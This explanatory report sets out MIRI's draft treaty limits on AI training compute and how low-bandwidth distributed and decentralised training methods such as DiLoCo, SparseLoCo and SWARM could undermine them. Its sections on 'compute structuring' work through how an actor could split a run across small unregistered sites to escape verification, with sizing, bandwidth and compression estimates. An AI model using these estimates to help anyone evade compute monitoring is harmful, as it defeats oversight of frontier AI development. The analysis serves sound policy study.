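# Restricting research on distributed and decentralised AI training: what it would cover and how it could be enforced

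## How regulators use chips and computing power to keep track of AI training

Distributed AI training means training a single AI model on computers at several distant sites. Developers have mostly trained the largest models in one or a few very big data centres, and most plans for limiting AI development depend on this because a government can find a building of that size and question its owner. Newer training methods let much smaller sites work together over ordinary internet connections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, therefore wants governments to restrict research into those methods. It has included this restriction in a draft international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. No government has adopted the draft, and no restriction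 of this kind is in force.

Whether it makes sense to restrict research on distributed and decentralised training depends on how regulators track AI training. They do this, or plan to, mostly through chips.

### Why ordinary training keeps the chips together

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these numbers. The computer takes a stretch of text, predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this with new batches of text for weeks or months. This first and largest phase is called pretraining. Later phases, called post-training, refine the model for uses such as conversation and programming.

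The usual measure of the whole job is FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A standard estimate of the total is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the corrections. The MIRI researcher Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the total for Llama 3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released openly in 2024, as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the formula, Meta must have used about 15.6 trillion tokens.

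Training a large AI model in a useful amount of time takes many chips. Nvidia's H100, the chip most people in the field use as a yardstick, performs at most 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1-405B. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s running in parallel.

Chips that share a job in this way have to exchange a lot of data. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips processes its own portion of the text and calculates its own corrections, and the groups must pool those corrections after every step before any of them can start the next. For a model of Llama's size, that means 405 billion numbers, or 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. How long the exchange takes depends on bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second. Rahman puts the standard connection in a modern data centre at 400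 gigabits per second or more. One such link could move the 810 gigabytes in about 16 seconds, and a data centre has thousands of links to divide the data between. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need 18 hours for each step. Chips that compute for seconds and then wait most of a day are almost no use, so developers put them in one building and connect them as tightly as they can.

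Rahman also points out practical reasons for keeping chips in one place. One crew can maintain everything, and chips that share memory recover more easily from hardware failures, which are common. Meta counted 419 of them in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B.

As a result, the largest training runs take place at a few very conspicuous sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts their power demand at well above 100 megawatts, enough for around 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

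### Limits on training runs and limits on clusters

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), computing power is easier to regulate than training data, algorithms or finished models because large training runs use electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and computing operations can be counted. It also helps that a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML makes, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement.

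A rule can cap the total computation in a training run, the speed of a cluster (a set of chips that work together), or both. Regulators express a training threshold, which applies to a run, as a total number of FLOP, and a registration threshold, which applies to a cluster, in operations per second. The cluster's speed multiplied by the length of the run gives the total FLOP.

On its own, a training threshold relies almost entirely on developers' honesty. Nobody can read the total computing power used in training off a finished model, and calculating it with the formula above requires the number of training tokens, which only the developer knows. Ansari criticises the American, European and British arrangements because they all rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and none includes an independent technical way to check those figures or discover unreported runs. Clusters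 are easier to trace because they have an address, an electricity supply and purchase records. A second threshold, for cluster size, makes the training threshold checkable if inspectors know of every cluster above that size and can see what runs on it, and if every smaller cluster is too slow to reach the training threshold in a useful time.

The main laws and proposals differ a lot in how far they go down this road.

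| Instrument | Training threshold | Registration threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Reporting above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Reporting above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Took effect October 2023, rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Extra safety duties above 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
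| California SB 53 | Transparency and incident reporting above 10^26 FLOP | None | In force since January 2026 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24, ban on post-training above 10^23 | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal only |

Of the three legal instruments, only the executive order had both limits, and they were not well matched. A speed of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster half that size, which did not itself have to be reported, could have reached 10^26 FLOP in under seven weeks while running at half its peak speed. The cluster limit would therefore not have exposed a developer who did not report such a run. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can administer this kind of reporting, though nobody tested it against a developer who wanted to cheat.

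The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to cross that threshold, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had done so by 2025. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but contains no formula for changing it. Ansari considers this a weakness because the computing used for frontier training has been doubling about every six months.

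SB 53 adds fines of up to $1 million. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. Its future is uncertain. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in general, and a bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal rules for developers who train models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, the bill would have stopped states from adding certain duties of their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors has since proposed to let more protective state laws stand. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still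 had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026.

### How the draft agreement would work

MIRI's technical governance team wrote the draft treaty, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of its fifteen articles with a commentary. The team believes that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, and argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, for decades if necessary. It acknowledges that experts disagree about the size of the danger and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today.

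The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. An Executive Council, initially just those two, would decide by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and update the technical definitions. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every "covered chip cluster" on its territory, meaning any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and ensure it is in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. Each state would also submit a register of its clusters, listing location, chip type, quantity and any available serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. Monitors at chip factories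 would track new chips until they are installed in a declared cluster.

Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be allowed under supervision. A developer would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. Training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more would be banned. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues chose a lower limit to leave a buffer in case algorithms keep improving. People could keep using existing models but could not post-train them with more than 10^23 FLOP. The Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

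Other articles cover activity that a chip register cannot detect. One restricts research on listed subjects, including distributed training, because better algorithms would let developers train increasingly capable models with permitted amounts of computing. Others protect whistleblowers and allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. If a state or group persists in building superintelligence, the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action. Scher and colleagues kept the main training thresholds and the 16-chip limit in the 2026 conference version.

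The two kinds of limit fit together much more closely here than they did in the executive order. Scher and colleagues show this with a sum about someone who owns exactly 16 H100s and so has nothing to register. Many developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which are coarser than 16-bit ones and which an H100 processes twice as fast, at 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. Suppose the chips spend half their peak capacity on useful work, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Then the cluster delivers

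16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate it reaches 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, in 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24, where the ban starts, takes two years. Small operators could therefore slip past the lower threshold easily, which Scher and colleagues think is probably acceptable. They assume that two years is impractically long for anyone who wants to pass the upper one. The same cluster would need twenty years to reach the EU's threshold.

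The ban's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is easier to break. The same 16 chips would pass it in 73 days, so the owner of a single unregistered cluster could break it without distributed training.

The limit is set at 16 chips because a lower one would cover more people and be harder to enforce. A set of 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals own one, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues still leave open lowering the limit to 8.

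### Distributed and decentralised training

One cluster would need two years, but eight such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would need only three months. Training across several sites is therefore a problem for the draft, and it comes in two forms that policy writers often confuse.

Kryś and colleagues propose a distinction between distributed and decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several physically distant pools of chips. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across more than one data centre. Companies do this largely because it is hard to get permits and enough electricity for a single huge site. Engineers used to call any training on several chips "distributed", but every large run now fits that description. In decentralised training, members of a community contribute the computers, and in its full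 form no central body coordinates them. The example given is INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents, communicating at typical internet speeds. Prime Intellect helped organise that run, and as of 2025 Kryś and colleagues knew of no training network without any central coordination.

Distributed and decentralised training both use low-communication methods, in which sites exchange data far less often than in ordinary training. A regulator can stop a whole distributed run by finding the one organisation behind it, which a court can summon. A fully decentralised run might have no such organisation, and its network could continue after losing any one participant. The developer most likely to evade a treaty is probably a well-funded one that distributes training across many small sites, which is the case Rahman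 analyses.

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for evading a reporting threshold by splitting a training run into pieces that each stay below it. This resembles structuring in banking, where a customer breaks up a large deposit to avoid a report to the authorities.

### How small sites undermine verification

Inspectors can currently verify a limit on AI training because frontier clusters are large, use a lot of power and belong to few owners. Splitting a training run across small sites makes verification harder, because each site uses less power and the sites could belong to many owners.

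Satellite images and public records reveal large data centres, but sixteen H100 chips fit into two servers. Scher and colleagues expect that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that finding sites with 10,000 is probably manageable. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Electricity use is no better a guide at that scale. Two such servers draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as 16 households by Kryś and colleagues' ratio, and many workshops and offices draw more. Rahman concludes that thermal and electrical monitoring would miss a site of this size. Even for large sites, power readings are an imperfect signal, because climate simulations or financial modelling can look much like AI training from outside. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often the method would raise false alarms.

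A regulator who wants to know about frontier training can currently ask a handful of companies. A developer who rents chips from several cloud providers, however, looks like a modest customer to each of them. The providers might notice signs of the training in the volume of data leaving their machines and the addresses it goes to, but Kryś and colleagues think detection would be hard unless the providers share what they know. In a decentralised network, the regulator could have to ask thousands of chip owners, many of them private individuals.

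This evasion would still be unlawful under the draft. Its definition of a cluster covers chips in one place, chips in separate machines with more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between them, and any chips "networked to perform workloads together", at whatever speed. A secret network of small sites is therefore one large unregistered cluster, and the draft forbids owners from breaking up a cluster to escape registration. In practice, though, no inspector watches a site that looks too small to register, so nobody verifies what its chips compute, and the total for the run is again whatever the developer chooses to report. Even if the authorities found a site, Rahman doubts that they could always prove it was part of a larger training operation.

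MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier verification study, by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that monitoring only large data centres gives would-be cheaters a reason to spread their training runs across many smaller ones. How well this would work depends on how much slow data exchange between sites impairs a run and how large a model each site's memory can hold.

Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need. Rahman argues that the same result takes more hardware in total, because a scattered network is less efficient than a single cluster. To match Meta's 16,384 H100s in groups of 16, a developer would need 1,024 sites before allowing for any lost efficiency. Somebody still has to make, sell and deliver all those chips,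 and they come from the same few factories however many sites they go to. For that reason, Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain effective, and MIRI recommends that governments track the chips themselves rather than the data centres.

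## How training works over slow connections

In the usual arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, or replica. The groups process separate portions of the text and pool their corrections after every step. Most methods for training over slow connections keep the replicas but reduce how often they exchange data, how much they send each time, or how long they wait for one another.

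### Averaging at every step

Each replica computes a gradient, a list of corrections with one number per parameter. The replicas average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical and the result is almost the same as training on all the text with one enormous machine. But a full-length gradient has to cross the network at every step.

The gradient for a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number. A consumer connection of 100 megabits per second needs about 4.4 hours to send it once. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research institute that tracks AI trends, contains a similar calculation for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, sending and receiving each update at 4 bytes per number would take eight days.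 The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training would take 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange under ten minutes at that speed would limit a developer to a model of 600 million parameters.

### DiLoCo: many local steps between exchanges

Replicas can avoid most of this traffic by training on their own for a while and comparing results only occasionally. Google DeepMind researchers showed that this works for language models: Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging, a method from 2017 for training a model on many phones without collecting their owners' data. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training. One round goes like this:

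1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text and sends nothing. It uses AdamW, the standard rule for turning gradients into parameter changes in language models.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the shared ones. The difference, called the pseudo-gradient, sums up all H steps in a single list as long as a gradient.
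4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. An outer update applies the average to the shared parameters, and every replica starts the next round from the result.

With k replicas, where θᵢ stands for the parameters of replica i after its local steps, the formulas are

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

m′ = βm + Δ

θ′ = θ − α(Δ + βm′)

Here Δᵢ is a replica's pseudo-gradient, Δ is the average, and θ′ is the new set of shared parameters. Momentum, m, is a running total of earlier averages in which older rounds fade. The outer learning rate α sets the size of the update, and β sets how slowly the momentum fades. Douillard and colleagues used α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. This form of momentum, called Nesterov momentum, worked best of the outer rules they tried.

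If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas finish their local steps with 0.90 and 0.94, the pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. Plain averaging (α = 1, β = 0) would set the parameter to 0.92. With momentum, the first outer update sets it to 1 − 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 0.894, slightly past both replicas' values. Momentum therefore pushes the shared model further in directions that the replicas agree on, and more so if they keep agreeing in later rounds.

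Communicating only once every H local steps divides the average communication time per step by H. At H = 500, the 4.4-hour exchange for the 100-billion-parameter model averages about 32 seconds per step.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, eight replicas trained for another 64,000 steps each, in 128 rounds of 500. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 on text it had not seen (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of computing reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. A single replica trained for eight times as many steps used the same amount of computing more effectively, reaching 14.72, but took eight times as long.

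The method also worked well when communication was infrequent or unreliable. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 worsened perplexity by only 2.9%, and randomly dropping half of all messages worsened it by 2.1%. Going from 8 to 64 replicas used eight times as much computing but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. All of these models were tiny by current standards, with at most 400 million parameters.

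### Smaller exchanges that overlap with computing

DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent but no smaller, and in its basic form the chips sit idle during each one. Training large models this way still requires too much bandwidth for a slow connection. Google researchers simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). With ordinary data parallelism, sites needed a connection of about 324 gigabits per second to keep their chips computing 95% of the time. DiLoCo with H = 300 cut this to 13 gigabits per second, which is still 130 times the speed of a 100-megabit line.

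*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduced three changes to the exchange. First, it divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged them in turn, which replaced one large burst of traffic with many small ones. Second, the replicas continued training while a fragment was in transit, then blended the returning update with what they had learned in the meantime. Third, it rounded each number in the pseudo-gradient to 4 bits.

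With all three changes, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens required exchanging 11 terabytes of data, compared with 4,418 terabytes using ordinary data parallelism. The resulting model predicted unseen text just as well. In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, a connection of 1 to 5 gigabits per second was enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while the ordinary method needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Larger models did not need a faster connection because each training step takes longer to compute, which leaves more time to send data. However, most of the real training, as opposed to the simulations, used only two replicas.

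Replicas can also leave most of the numbers out of the message. An algorithm called SparseLoCo does this, and Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), who developed it at the company Covenant AI and at universities in Montreal, describe it in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. Each replica divides its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers, picks the few per cent with the largest magnitude in every block, and rounds those to 2 bits. It keeps everything it did not send in a local store, e, and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. This is called error feedback:

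eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(Top-k(eᵢ))

eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ

θ ← θ − α × (average of all sᵢ)

Top-k selects the largest numbers, Q rounds them, and sᵢ is the message. If β is 0.95 and a parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.01 in every round, which is too small to be selected, its stored value grows to 0.0195 after two rounds and 0.0285 after three. The stored value would approach 0.2 if it were never sent, but it will probably become large enough to be sent before then, so small but steady changes are delayed rather than lost.

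In earlier experiments, from 2025, Douillard and colleagues found that sending only the largest numbers hurt training significantly more than rounding did. Sarfi and colleagues got similarly poor results when they added this selection to DiLoCo, even with error feedback. They suspect the cause is the outer momentum, which keeps reinforcing the few large entries until they outweigh the others. SparseLoCo drops this shared momentum, and its store of unsent changes has much the same effect.

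In a test on a model with 512 million parameters, with eight replicas and H = 15, each SparseLoCo message was 17 megabytes, compared with 512 megabytes for DiLoCo and about a gigabyte for ordinary training. Sarfi and colleagues measured quality by loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better. SparseLoCo's loss was 2.70, almost as good as ordinary training's 2.69 and better than DiLoCo's 2.76. With 2 billion parameters and 16 replicas, the losses were closer together, at 2.36 for SparseLoCo, 2.34 for ordinary training and 2.37 for DiLoCo.

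*Covenant-72B* describes a later, much larger run that used the method to compress the exchange 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Based on this result, Rahman assumes 150-fold compression in his estimates for a secret network. At that ratio, the 200-gigabyte exchange shrinks to 1.3 gigabytes, which takes 107 seconds to send over a 100-megabit line.

How much this helps depends on how long the local steps take. Suppose that a node has 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered, and that they deliver 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second, as in Scher and colleagues' sum. If each replica reads a million tokens per step, a step takes

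6 × 10^11 × 10^6 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 38 seconds.

The table shows what happens at different values of H if the chips wait during every exchange.

| Local steps between exchanges (H) | Sending time per step, uncompressed | Share of time computing | Sending time per step, compressed 150 times | Share of time computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 hours | 0.2% | 107 seconds | 26% |
| 20 | 13 minutes | 5% | 5.3 seconds | 88% |
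| 100 | 2.7 minutes | 19% | 1.1 seconds | 97% |
| 500 | 32 seconds | 54% | 0.2 seconds | 99% |

Without compression, the chips are idle almost half the time even with 500 local steps, whereas with compression 20 steps are enough to keep them fairly busy. These figures include only the time spent sending, and receiving can take longer. Each replica selects different numbers, so their messages cannot be summed into one of the same size. In the simplest scheme, every node downloads every other node's message, which for eight nodes takes about 12 minutes at this speed. That delay is still tolerable at H = 100, where the replicas compute for over an hour between exchanges, and nodes could avoid some of the idle time by training while they download.

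### Replicas that drift apart

Replicas that train separately on different text end up with different parameters, and their average may be worse than any of them. Rahman compares this to two walkers who descend parallel valleys, where the midpoint between the walkers is on the hill separating the valleys. In most of the large runs he models, this divergence wastes more computing than anything else.

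The most systematic measurements come from Charles and colleagues. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, and searched for the best settings in each case. They fixed H at 30 and kept the total amount of text the same however many replicas shared it, so any increase in loss is a real cost of splitting the work. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. Some of the resulting losses were:

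| Parameters | Ordinary data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | Not tested |

Adding replicas raises the loss, but by less in larger models. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two, it was lower than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above. With one, it was lower at every size, because a single replica has no others to drift from and still benefits from the outer momentum.

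Charles and colleagues also found that a high H does less harm to larger models, and that the methods kept their ranking with up to 16 times the usual amount of training text. Both findings favour someone limited to small sites and slow connections.

A difference of 1% in loss looks trivial, but it takes a lot of computing to make up. Charles and colleagues summarised their results in the formula

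L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. By this formula, doubling the number of replicas raises the loss by about 0.8%. To get back to the old loss, a developer needs a model about 8.5% larger. Since larger models also call for proportionally more text, that means about 18% more computing for each doubling. Epoch AI concludes from the same experiments that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the computing, and that a naive extrapolation to 10,000 nodes would require six times as much computing as training in one place.

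Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 replicas. The formula is based on tests with at most eight, and it doesn't account for the fact that the penalty tends to shrink in larger models, so it could overstate the penalty for a large run. Still, SparseLoCo has not removed the problem. When Sarfi and colleagues went from 8 to 32 replicas with H = 50, SparseLoCo's best loss rose from 2.78 to 2.88 and DiLoCo's rose from 2.81 to 2.93, while ordinary training stayed at 2.69.

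### Splitting a model that does not fit on one node

A replica has to fit in its node's memory. At 4 bytes per number, AdamW needs 12 bytes for each parameter: four for the parameter itself and eight for two running averages of its gradients. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1,200 gigabytes. A node of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which would leave little memory for the calculations. Rahman puts a model of 91 billion parameters on such a node. A consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes could hold about 2 billion parameters.

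DiLoCo makes this worse because each node also stores the shared parameters and the outer momentum, which increases the memory it needs by two-thirds. The streaming version needs these only for the fragment being sent and can keep the rest in the computer's ordinary memory. Douillard and colleagues estimate that this reduces the extra load to 2% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

Adding nodes gives the developer more computing power but does not allow a larger model. The developer can only train the same small model on more text, well past the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Some extra training is useful because smaller models need less computing to run afterwards, but a long run on a small model eventually wastes most of the computing.

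The alternative is to split one copy of the model across several nodes, so that no node has to hold all of it. In pipeline parallelism, the first node holds the first few layers of the model, the second node holds the next few, and so on. The first node processes a piece of text and passes its results, called activations, to the second. When the text has gone through all the layers, gradients travel back along the same route.

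Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) adapted this to unreliable machines in *SWARM Parallelism*. A fixed pipeline stops when one of its nodes fails. In SWARM, several nodes can do the work of each stage, and the system sends work along temporary, random routes through those that are available. If a node fails, others move to the stage that is short of capacity. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters, which would have had about 13 billion if it had not reused the same parameters in several layers. They used T4s, small Nvidia chips rented cheaply on terms that let the provider take them back at any time, with connections of under 200 megabits per second.

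Pipelines suit large models better than small ones. If a developer doubles the width of a model's layers, each node has twice as many activations to send but four times as much arithmetic to do, so there is more time to send each activation. SWARM Parallelism calls this the square-cube law.

Even so, pipelines put a heavy load on a slow connection. In a model whose layers are 10,000 numbers wide, each token produces 20 kilobytes of activations at every boundary between nodes. A batch of a million tokens produces 20 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit line takes 27 minutes to send, and a similar amount has to come back as gradients. Raising H doesn't help, because this traffic occurs within every step. The only remedy is to shrink the activations. The start-up Pluralis Research trains its models so that the activations can vary in only a limited number of directions, which according to Epoch AI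 makes them up to 100 times smaller. A 100-fold reduction would cut the 27 minutes to 16 seconds.

Pipelines and DiLoCo can be combined. Each group of nodes can hold one replica of the model, split across its nodes, which exchange activations at every step, while the groups exchange pseudo-gradients only occasionally. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) does this with SparseLoCo, applying it separately to each stage of the split model. Rahman finds the combination worthwhile for networks with very many nodes, where a larger model makes up for the quality lost by compressing activations.

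Splitting the model is the most important technique for consumer hardware, because it lets a graphics card help train a model far too big for its own memory. Epoch AI lists other ways to divide the work. Mixture-of-experts models consist of many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token, and some researchers place these sub-networks on different nodes. Others give each node a different part of a long text.

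### Failures and mixed chips

In DiLoCo and its streaming version, all replicas have to reach the exchange at the same time. If one is slow, the others wait, and if one fails, the run may stop. A network of borrowed or second-hand machines would have this problem constantly. The largest data centres also have it constantly, because they contain so many parts. Google's latest version is mainly a response to the problem in data centres (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*).

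The replicas, here called learners, no longer wait for one another. Each trains at its own pace and regularly reports its progress to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared parameters. When a fragment of the model is due for an update, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, and that number can be as low as one. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for stragglers. It then combines the learners' changes, giving each a weight of

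w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

where both numbers count from the learner's last update. A learner that has read more text therefore counts for more, and so does one that has read it in larger batches. The synchroniser sends the new fragment to the learners while they continue training. A learner that breaks down has a weight of zero until it returns.

The team tested this by simulating failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, which means one fails every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. The figure for ordinary data parallelism was 58%, even in a version that carries on with fewer chips after a failure. The 5-billion-parameter models trained by the two methods scored about the same on tests of language and image understanding. The actual hardware had only thousands of chips, and the largest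 model in any of the experiments had 9 billion parameters.

In another experiment, half the learners ran on one type of Google TPU chip and half on another, and the slowest were 18% behind the fastest before the team added more variation. Waiting for every learner kept the chips usefully busy 84% of the time. Waiting for at least one learner, plus the short extra wait, raised this to 100%, and the model was about as good. Without the extra wait, the model was clearly worse, because the synchroniser often updated the shared model using only one learner's results.

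Learners can also join partway through. A model of 2 billion parameters finished in 62% of the normal time when the team quadrupled the number of learners for part of the run. Ordinary data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80% of the normal time, because it lost more time adding them. A company can use this flexibility to get more out of idle or ageing chips, which Epoch AI believes is one reason Google and Meta do so much research on distributed training. The same features would suit an evader who has to buy whatever chips are available.

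### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Post-training often relies on reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, typically in mathematics or programming, and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes attempts like the better ones more likely. Developers use this method to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

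Updating the parameters requires chips to be as closely coordinated as in pretraining, but nodes can generate attempts separately because each attempt is independent of the others. A node can download the model, generate attempts and send back only text and scores. A 10,000-token attempt takes up tens of kilobytes, whereas the gradient of the 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes. A generating node also needs less memory, mainly 2 bytes per parameter to store the model, because it can do without most of the 12 bytes per parameter that AdamW requires.

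The updated parameters still have to reach the generating nodes, and sending an uncompressed copy of the 100-billion-parameter model takes 4.4 hours at 100 megabits per second. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids much of this waiting by letting the generating nodes continue with a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates old, while the new one arrives.

Generation also accounts for a large share of the work, so most of the chips can be in places with poor connections. Chips generate text slowly because they produce one token at a time and spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. In INTELLECT-2, a post-training run that Prime Intellect organised in 2025, the generating nodes used four times as much computing as the nodes that updated the model. The developers deliberately raised this share by discarding every group of attempts from which the model had nothing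 to learn, such as those in which every attempt scored the same. Kryś and colleagues therefore consider post-training particularly well suited to distributed and decentralised networks.

### Coordination without a trusted centre

All of these techniques still require coordination. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways a training network can depend on a centre. One server may combine all the updates, as the synchroniser does in Decoupled DiLoCo, or an organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines. A peer-to-peer network would have to operate without such a server or organisation.

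Nodes can average their updates without a server. In a common method called a ring all-reduce, each node divides its update into as many pieces as there are nodes and passes one piece at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After two trips round the ring, every node has the complete total. Each node sends data totalling roughly twice the size of its update, however many nodes take part, but one failed node breaks the ring. Nodes can instead average within small groups and change the groups every round, so that the results gradually spread through the network. A new node can get the current parameters and instructions from any other node, and if a node disappears, the rest reorganise and carry on.

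Trust is harder to establish. A company that owns all its sites can assume they do the work it gives them. In an open network, a participant might send random numbers to collect a reward without doing any training, or deliberately send updates that damage the model. The other nodes need a way to check contributions. Kryś and colleagues describe designs in which participants supply cryptographic proofs of their work. Nodes can also test an update on a copy of the model to see whether its predictions improve. *Covenant-72B* (2026) combines SparseLoCo with a reward system called Gauntlet, which lets people join without permission. Epoch AI expects trust and coordination to take a lot of engineering work but not to prevent large runs.

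A developer who secretly owns every site in a network could skip all of this and use a central synchroniser, which is simpler and more efficient. The remaining obstacles would be drift between replicas, the memory of each node and the cost of chips.

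## What has been trained over the internet so far

Since late 2024, several groups have trained language models from scratch over ordinary internet connections. The largest well-documented run, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. All three runs in the table used between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the range in which MIRI's draft agreement would allow training only under supervision.

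| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2024 | Announced March 2026 | 14 May to 23 June 2026 |
| Organiser | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Total computing | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
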